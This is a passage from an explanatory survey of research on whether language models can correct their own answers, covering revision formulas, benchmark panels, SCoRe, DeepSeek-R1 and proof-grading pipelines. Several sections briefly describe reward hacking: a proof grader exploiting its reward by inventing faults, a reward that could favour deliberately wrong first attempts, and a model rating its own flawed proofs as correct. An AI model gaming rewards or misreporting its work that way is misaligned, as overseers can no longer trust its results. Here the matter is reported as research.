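change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h

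Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first answered 230 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly, or 17.4%. Revision repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones (19.1%). That is a net gain of 337 answers, or 25.5 percentage points. A model with the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 90% would lose accuracy, because it would have few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil:

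0.10 × 35.0 − 0.90 × 19.1 = −13.7 points

Setting the change to zero gives a break-even accuracy of r/(r + h), which is about 65% for these rates. The formula has the same form as the long-run share in the model of errors and repairs within a text. If both rates stayed fixed, repeated revision would move accuracy towards 65% from either side. In practice the rates probably change, because errors that survive one review are likely to be harder to fix.

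The table applies the formula to four of Zhang's results. BoolQ is a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
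| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Revision still lowered the larger model's accuracy because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to correct itself.

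Better models may also repair a smaller share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8%. Out of 100 questions, the DeepSeek model would get six wrong and repair one, so changing one of its 94 right answers to a wrong one would cancel the gain.

### Zhang's 29 models

Zhang compared first and revised answers from 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Among the larger changes, Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Nearly all the models started above 80% on BoolQ, which left them little room to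 improve, but many also started that high on Corr2Cause, where losses were less common.

Zhang also tested five review prompts on 11 models, using the same first answers to BoolQ questions each time. One prompt was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral prompt lowered it the least. The stronger prompts to switch made more additional answers wrong than right. These results support Liu and colleagues' claim that wording matters, but not their claim that a neutral prompt makes revision helpful for every model.

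A system could also revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers, or gates, to pick these answers using information available after the first answer, such as the probabilities of its tokens. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only those the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, revision without a gate improved Qwen3-Coder's accuracy by 27.6 points, and using the gate eliminated the entire gain. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that every gate was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

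Zhang also acknowledges that the panel contains no commercial frontier models and no difficult recent test, and that the 29 models did not all use the same procedure. Zhang could check complete pairs of first and revised answers for only two of the 82 combinations of model and test. In one of them, Olmo-3-7B showed no change, partly because the scoring rule kept the first answer whenever the model failed to state a clear decision.

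The low starting scores on GSM8K are another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-7B began at 21.7% in Zhang's tests but at 83.6% in Liu and colleagues'. Such a large difference probably comes from how the researchers prompted the models or read their answers. Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain may therefore include answers that were first marked wrong for something other than faulty reasoning. The formula holds either way, but the rates may not apply elsewhere.

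### Checking again and again

Letting a model revise until it judges its answer correct depends heavily on its ability to recognise a right answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), using eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. In their method, a model writes its reasoning as separate steps. If it judges the result wrong, it names the first faulty step, and the system removes that step and everything after it before the model continues. On the pencil problem, the model would keep "27 × 10 = 270" and redo 27 × 4 without the wrong line in its context.

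Dividing the reasoning into steps made it easier for models to locate errors, which Tyen and colleagues had found they did poorly. The system usually went back far enough to remove the first error, and models were then two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as when that error remained. When models were told which solutions were wrong, based on an answer key, accuracy rose by 20–40% over ordinary chains of thought, although part of this gain came from writing the reasoning in steps.

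Without the key, the models flagged about a third of their correct answers as wrong. Revision spoiled 10.9% of the answers that were right at first and repaired 6.2% of those that were wrong. By Zhang's formula, revision at those rates would help only a model with an initial accuracy below about 36%. Samanta and colleagues also tried nine checks at a time. Revising when most of the nine found an error spoiled slightly more right answers than revising after a single check. Revising only when all nine found an error spoiled 6.0% of the right answers, but repaired only 3.5% of the wrong ones.

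The share of correct answers that the models flagged rose sharply over successive rounds, but part of this rise may come from differences in the problems that remained. Samanta and colleagues grouped problems by the round in which the model accepted its solution, so the later groups contain only problems on which it had already rejected several attempts. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model gets worse at judging the same answer.

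How a run ended helped indicate whether revision had improved the answer. When the model accepted its final answer, revision had spoiled 2.5% of the initially right answers and corrected 6.4% of the wrong ones. Revision spoiled 51.3% of the initially right answers when the model reported an error but couldn't find one, and 77.4% when it ran out of rounds. Samanta and colleagues therefore made the system return the first answer in those last two cases, which turned the overall loss into a gain. They leave open whether this is true self-correction or just a good way of trying again.

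### Some tasks are easier to review

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods across a range of models, using about 100 questions per test. Self-Refine raised average GSM8K accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but simply asking for a chain of thought raised it to 92.0%. Reflexion lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points without external tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. Self-Refine's most impressive gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so the first answers must have had some problem besides lack of knowledge.

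The best evidence that a model can correct itself without help comes from a task where checking is much easier than solving. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked them to make each formula true by setting its variables to true or false. Finding the right values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the formula once. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

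The same model did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another. It changed its clue on about 99% of turns, so it was evidently replacing clues without checking them. Across a varied set of reasoning tasks, the average gain from revision was larger on tasks whose answers other language models had rated easier to verify.

These results count against Tao and colleagues' broader conclusion that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. A second pass adds no facts about a logical formula, but the extra computation can expose a mistake. Their comparison with people also counts against it. On the same mathematics questions and under the same conditions, people's average score rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, so a lack of outside information can't fully explain why the models' scores barely changed. The models showed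 some ability to detect errors, because they revised wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, but they often replaced one wrong answer with another.

The five models did worse at inferring a film's rating from the text of a review, a task with no clear procedure for checking the answer. All five moved further from the true rating on the second pass, when the prompt asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt that asked them to revise only if they found a specific error reduced the drop in accuracy considerably but didn't eliminate it.

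### What about reasoning models?

Reasoning models already check their work in the chain of thought, so a separate review has less to add. After a review, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.3% on Tao and colleagues' mathematics questions and fell from 53.6% to 52.0% on their questions about the order of events. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also found little extra benefit for reasoning models, although its main example is DeepSeek-V3, which most researchers would not call a reasoning model.

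In Zhang's panel, all five small models trained on R1's output gained 1.6 to 6.5 points on GSM8K from a second pass. Some of this gain may come from having more tokens for reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another model in the panel, ran out of tokens on about half of its first attempts, and a second pass gives such a model a chance to finish.

The strongest models Stav and colleagues tested were from Google's Gemini Pro line. After revision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100% on the logical formulas and from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 34.2% to 35.4% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The gain was small because the model corrected 16% of its wrong answers but also changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy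 if it had started above 37%.

*AstroAlertBench* (2026) reports a better result for Claude Opus 4.7, which corrected some of its mistakes in classifying astronomical observations without changing any right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did change some right answers to wrong ones. These results come from one specialised task, and they are evidence of unaided self-correction only if the second prompt gave the models no new information.

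Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a majority vote, so their results can't show whether Gemini's gains came from reviewing its answers or just from the extra computation. Recovery rates are also hard to measure in very accurate models. A model that gets 97% of 1,000 questions right has only 30 errors to fix, so a few lucky changes can make its recovery rate look much better than it is.

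## Can a model be trained to check itself?

Most of the models that did badly when asked to review their answers had never been trained to do so. Developers can train a model to correct its answers either by giving it good corrections to imitate or by rewarding its own corrections when they work. So far, rewards have worked much better than imitation.

### Why imitating corrections works poorly

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind first tried training a model to imitate examples of corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and then revise its answers. They kept the cases in which a wrong answer became right and trained the model to reproduce them. In a second version, they built the examples by pairing a wrong solution with a right one.

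The table compares both versions with SCoRe, the method they developed afterwards. Its last two columns convert their figures into recovery and harm rates.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Imitating constructed pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
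| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training the model to imitate successful revisions made it change even more right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because every training example began with a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues then added examples in which a right answer stayed right. After that, the model changed right answers to wrong ones less often, but it also corrected wrong answers less often. The model trained on constructed pairs stopped making either kind of change.

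The examples also contain mistakes the model made before training, while the trained model makes different ones. As training on constructed pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The same happened in programming, where training raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

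### Rewarding improvement between attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on mistakes it currently makes, which removes the mismatch between the mistakes in its training data and its own. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded right answers in the ordinary way, the model learned to give a good first answer and repeat it. Repeating a right answer received the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so the reward gave the model no reason to learn to correct.

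SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α = 2, the model earns 3 points in total for going from wrong to right, 2 for being right twice, and 0 for being wrong twice, and it loses a point for changing a right answer to a wrong one. First-attempt accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points, so deliberately wrong first answers evidently weren't a serious problem here, even though these totals seem to reward them.

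On MATH, a second attempt lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points, but raised accuracy by 4.4 points after SCoRe. Nearly all of this 15.6-point difference came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe's advantage over ordinary training is smaller. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained to answer only once got 61.8% right on its first attempt, so SCoRe's final 64.4% is a gain of 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems. The programming results were stronger, with a second attempt adding 12.2 points after SCoRe, compared with 3.0 before.

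The SCoRe paper also compares revision with voting, which many studies of self-correction don't do. Voting among 32 solutions raised accuracy on MATH by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not afterwards, so these gains come from unaided self-correction. The results are from 2024 models and a single round of revision.

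### Self-checks that nobody rewarded

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model that began to write checks of its own reasoning without being rewarded for doing so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained this model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a set format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased, which the company called an "aha moment".

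A reward for the final answer can encourage checking indirectly. For each question, the training program sampled 16 responses and compared each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers to the pencil problem are right, each of those four responses has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other 12 has −0.58. Training then makes every token in the four correct responses more likely. If one of them contains "27 × 4 = 98" followed by a correction, the correction becomes more likely. But so does any irrelevant remark in those responses, so this kind of training can also teach a model to write checks that have no effect on the answer.

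Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it sometimes. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

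The researchers looked for four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, especially the first two. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first trained Llama on example solutions that displayed them. Llama then caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning, even when every example had ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens didn't help, so the benefit came from the habits and not from writing more.

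Gandhi and colleagues also got Llama to match Qwen by pretraining it further on mathematical web pages chosen to contain more of these habits. A small model's ability to learn self-checking therefore seems to depend heavily on its pretraining data. It is less clear whether this holds for much larger models, or for tasks less suited to trial and error than Countdown.

### Telling a real check from an apparent one

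*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote phrases like "wait" and "Aha" in a test of 500 mathematics questions. R1-Zero wrote more of them, but more reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. The paper suggests that responses grew longer during training partly because of a flaw in the training formula. The formula spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one.

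In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 cases the word still appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models picked it up when developers trained them on another model's chains of thought. Reinforcement learning did make "wait" far more common in some models that already used it.

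So the "aha moment" was probably an existing habit growing stronger. The 17 models may still do some checking. Late in its training on Countdown, for example, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

Counting phrases can't settle whether a model is checking, but an experiment with planted errors can help. Kou and colleagues take a correct partial solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error. They let the model continue both and record how often it writes "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. From the hit rate (after an error) and the false-alarm rate (after correct steps), they compute

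d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose training raises a model's hit rate from 60% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%. It now catches more errors, but d′ is 1.1 both before and after, so it has only become quicker to raise an alarm. In OLMo-3, an open model, Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made "wait" a better signal of errors and also made the model readier to write it when nothing was wrong.

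Noticing an error is useful only if the model then fixes it, so researchers also need to check whether the answer changes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They marked every point where a model reached a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

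The high rate of confirmation is partly to be expected from accurate models, because a good check of a right answer should confirm it. Kang and colleagues also count only what comes after the first complete answer as checking. If a model writes "27 × 4 = 98", corrects it two lines later and then arrives at 320, they count 320 as a successful first try. Their result shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but it doesn't show how many errors the models fix before reaching that answer.

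Training on reflection did help, but unexpectedly it did so mostly by improving models' first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on chains of thought cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the most reflection scored about four points higher than those trained on the least, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. The researchers suspect this is because chains with more reflection contain several ways to solve the same problem.

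### Training the judgement itself

A developer can teach checking directly by rewarding right judgements instead of right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with three Qwen2.5 models. Each model solved mathematics problems, and a program compared its answers with an answer key. The model then saw its own solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and earned a reward only for correctly saying which were right. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models in the usual way, rewarding only right answers. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

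| Parameters | Accuracy: trained to solve | Accuracy: trained to verify | Tokens: trained to solve | Tokens: trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote much less. A plausible reason is that the surest way to judge an answer is to work through the problem, so learning to judge also involves practice at solving. However, the largest model did worse on some hard problems when trained to judge, scoring 11.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 18.1% when trained to solve.

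Chen and colleagues conclude that the reverse doesn't hold, and that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to verify solutions, but their results vary with model size. They tested how well each model judged solutions written by a different model. Training to solve left the smallest model's accuracy almost unchanged, at about 46%, while training to verify raised it to 62.3%. Training to solve made the middle model worse at judging, but it improved the largest model's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, nearly as much as training to verify did (69.5%). The claimed asymmetry may therefore shrink as models grow.

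To see whether the new skill carried over into reasoning, they planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models finish the solutions. The model trained to verify reached the right answer much more often than the one trained to solve, which did only slightly better than the original model. This is better evidence than counting how often a model reflects, because the model has to overcome the error to succeed. Alternating the two kinds of training worked best overall for the smallest and largest models, with averages of 22.7% and 40.3%.

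Another approach trains a model to correct single steps. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduces SFS-DPO, which trains the model on pairs of possible continuations. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one. In the second, the wrong step is already in the context, and the model learns to prefer correcting it to continuing from it. For example, after "27 × 4 = 98", it should prefer "Wait, that's wrong: 27 × 4 = 108" to "270 + 98 = 368". A variant adds error explanations written by GPT-4o.

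The researchers tested both versions on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The gains were consistent but small, and much of the largest gain came from the first stage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over four tests rose from 65.0% to 69.8% with the first stage alone, to 70.2% with both stages, and to 70.4% with the explanations added. The corresponding averages for Qwen2.5-14B were 68.9%, 68.8%, 69.4% and 69.9%. The researchers suggest that newer models gain less because they already correct themselves more often. Another possible reason is that the wrong steps came from an existing collection rather than from the model being trained, the same mismatch that made imitation work poorly for Kumar and colleagues.

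### Proofs, where an answer key isn't enough

All these methods compare a final answer with an answer key at some point in training. A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare, and in other problems a model can reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning. Programs can check proofs written in a formal language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary language.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's attempt to train a model to judge ordinary proofs. When the researchers asked an earlier model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to mark the proof correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws. They addressed this in several steps.

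They first trained a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. The grader had to describe any faults and give a score s′, and its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score.

A grader can exploit this reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the faults. To prevent that, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, again using mathematicians' ratings as examples. They then multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating of its critique. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed equally accurate. But the ratings came from the second model, so they aren't an independent measure.

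Next came the model that writes proofs, which had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. Leaving out a requirement about format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-critique)

The grader supplied the proof's score, and the accuracy of the self-score was again 1 − |s′ − s|. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the model claims it is perfect, the reward R is 0. If the model gives the same proof a 0 and explains the flaw well, R is 0.24. If the proof is perfect and the model assesses it accurately, R is 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing it before finishing.

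As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the grader needed new examples. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and had the second model check every reported fault. A proof kept a low score if the second model confirmed enough of the reports, and scored 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels, so the models were supplying their own rewards, which has risks.

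The finished model writes and grades proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about once in 850 tries. But repeated checks by one model aren't independent, and a proof with a flaw the model can't recognise would pass every time.

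The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, but Shao and colleagues don't name them or say whether they were independent. The Putnam problems had also been public for nearly a year, so related material may have been in the training data. Shao and colleagues also report that proofs improved over successive revisions, but those scores came from the system's own grader.

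Shao and colleagues report that the model usually identified real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete, while its complete solutions passed all 64 checks. A model that can judge its own work should behave this way, though they give no error rates for this behavior.

### Careful checking without extra training

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a similar result by prompting existing models. A model first writes a solution and tries to improve it. With a new prompt, the same model then acts as a strict grader, checking each step and listing any critical errors and gaps without fixing them. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints. It then revises the solution and grades it again. The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes five times, and gives up if serious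 faults keep appearing.

Huang and Yang ran this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools. They report that each model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and failed on the sixth. (They give this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) They published the full proofs but named no outside grader. MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions, had earlier let each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

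MathArena independently tested the procedure on a university competition held after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the procedure, which would have placed it third among the 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd.

This success is surprising given how little prompted review had helped earlier models. Unlike those models, these are reasoning models, which have had far more training in working through problems. The grader also gets its own prompt, whereas DeepSeek's earlier model assessed its proof in the same response that produced it and claimed success too readily. The procedure uses much more computation, too. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, so the second step helped partly by letting it continue. Huang and Yang didn't measure how often the grader was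 right, so it's unclear how much the checking itself helped.

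## How much of the improvement depends on checks from outside the model?

In Huang and Yang's procedure, a language model grades its own proofs. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks LLMs are useful for proposing solutions but should not decide which ones to accept. He would leave that decision to something else, ideally a sound verifier, which is a checker that never accepts a wrong answer.

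### Is checking easier than solving?

The hope that models can correct themselves rests largely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one, as it is for logical formulas. Graph colouring is another standard example, where the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that checking a solution need not be easier than producing one for an LLM, even if it is for a procedure that works through the problem. They think LLMs do something closer to retrieval, producing text that resembles their training data. If so, the difficulty of the underlying problem doesn't matter, and there is no reason for a model to be better at judging solutions than at producing them. They see little reason to expect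 accurate critiques from a model trained on correct answers but not on corrections.

Some of their evidence comes from Blocksworld, a planning task of rearranging stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with misleading names for the actions and objects, which doesn't affect a conventional planning program. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the 600 renamed ones, so it evidently relied on familiar wording.

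The argument depends on the premise about retrieval, which fits newer models less well. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a later paper from the same group, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. They call the model an approximate reasoner. Stav and colleagues' results on logical formulas also count against the argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its errors on that task without outside help, as one would expect if checking were easier for it than solving.

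### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a system called LLM-Modulo, in which an LLM proposes plans and other programs check them. Suppose a traveller wants a four-day trip for under $900. The LLM first helps the traveller fill in missing details, such as the dates. It then proposes an itinerary and converts it into the format that each checking program needs. One program adds up the prices, another confirms that the connections are possible, and others assess matters of taste. A controller combines their feedback into a new prompt, and the LLM tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every check on a firm requirement, or when the system reaches its limit on rounds.

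This system lets LLMs judge matters of taste, but not firm requirements. LLMs may also help experts write the checking programs, if the experts review the result. People take no part in the loop, partly because someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer, as questioners did when they unknowingly gave cues to the horse Clever Hans.

Any plan the system returns is guaranteed to meet the requirements that the programs check, but it may miss others, such as a traveller's need for a visa, if nobody has written a rule for them. The system may also fail to find a plan, because it relies on the LLM to propose one. With a plan checker in the loop, accuracy reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds but only about 10% on the renamed version, where the LLM had difficulty proposing plausible plans. Logical Intelligence describes Kona as playing a role much like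 that of these checking programs, but a learned energy function comes with no guarantee of soundness.

### Self-critique compared with a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks: graph colouring, the two versions of Blocksworld, and Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

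In one arrangement, GPT-4 judged its own answers, wrote critiques and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound verifier judged the answers instead. In a third, the researchers repeated the original prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. They also took a majority vote among 15 answers, with no verifier.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | 15 fresh attempts with verifier | Vote among 15 |
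|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, then produced worse answers. In ordinary Blocksworld it rejected only 15% of correct plans, and self-critique raised accuracy.

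Fresh attempts did about as well as feedback on most tasks, so Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. In Blocksworld, however, feedback that named the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%.

The last two columns show how much the verifier contributes. GPT-4 found a right answer to 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles within 15 attempts, but a majority vote picked the right answer to only 6%. A program can check whether an expression equals 24 without being given the answer, so people can use this verifier on new problems. That makes it fairer help than the answer keys used in early self-correction experiments.

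### The arithmetic of sampling and selecting

If a share a of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct (a = 10%) and the model makes 50 independent attempts (k = 50), the chance that at least one is correct is 99.5%. A verifier that makes no mistakes would therefore raise the success rate from 10% to 99.5%.

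Real gains from repeated attempts are smaller than a constant success rate would predict. GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 puzzles in one attempt. If every puzzle had that same 5% chance, 25 attempts would solve 72% of them, but in Stechly and colleagues' experiment they solved 42%. For graph colouring, where one attempt solved 16% of problems, the same formula predicts 99%, and the result was 44%. This is probably because problems differ in difficulty. The model may nearly always solve some problems and almost never solve many others, and repeated attempts add little in either case.

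Verifiers that make mistakes create a bigger problem. Suppose the verifier passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Fifty attempts with a = 10% contain, on average, five right answers and 45 wrong ones. A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones accepts 4.5 of each, so only half of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more attempts doesn't change this share, because it increases both numbers in the same proportion. If the verifier passes only 1% of wrong answers, 91% of the accepted answers are right. The table shows how much stricter a verifier must be on harder problems, assuming it always passes 90% of right answers.

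| Attempts that are right | Passes 10% of wrong answers | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4's error rates as a verifier help explain its poor results. In graph colouring, it passed about 4% of right answers and 6.5% of wrong ones. The formula predicts that only 11% of the colourings GPT-4 accepted would be right, less than the 16% it got without checking. For Game of 24, the formula predicts that 29% of accepted answers would be right, but self-critique solved only 3% of the puzzles. The researchers had measured the error rates on easier puzzles as well, and GPT-4's mistaken critiques may have spoiled its later attempts.

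Combining several weak verifiers can produce a strong one. Suppose two verifiers each pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. Then 81% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones will pass both. If 10% of the answers are right before checking (a = 10%), 90% of those that pass both will be right. But if both verifiers are copies of one model, they may miss the same errors. This could happen with the 64 checks by DeepSeek's trained proof grader. Stechly and colleagues expect practical systems to use a collection of partial critics, each with its own criteria. Such critics are more likely than copies of one model to catch different mistakes, though each can still approve a plan that fails for a reason outside its criteria.

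### Reasoning models with a verifier

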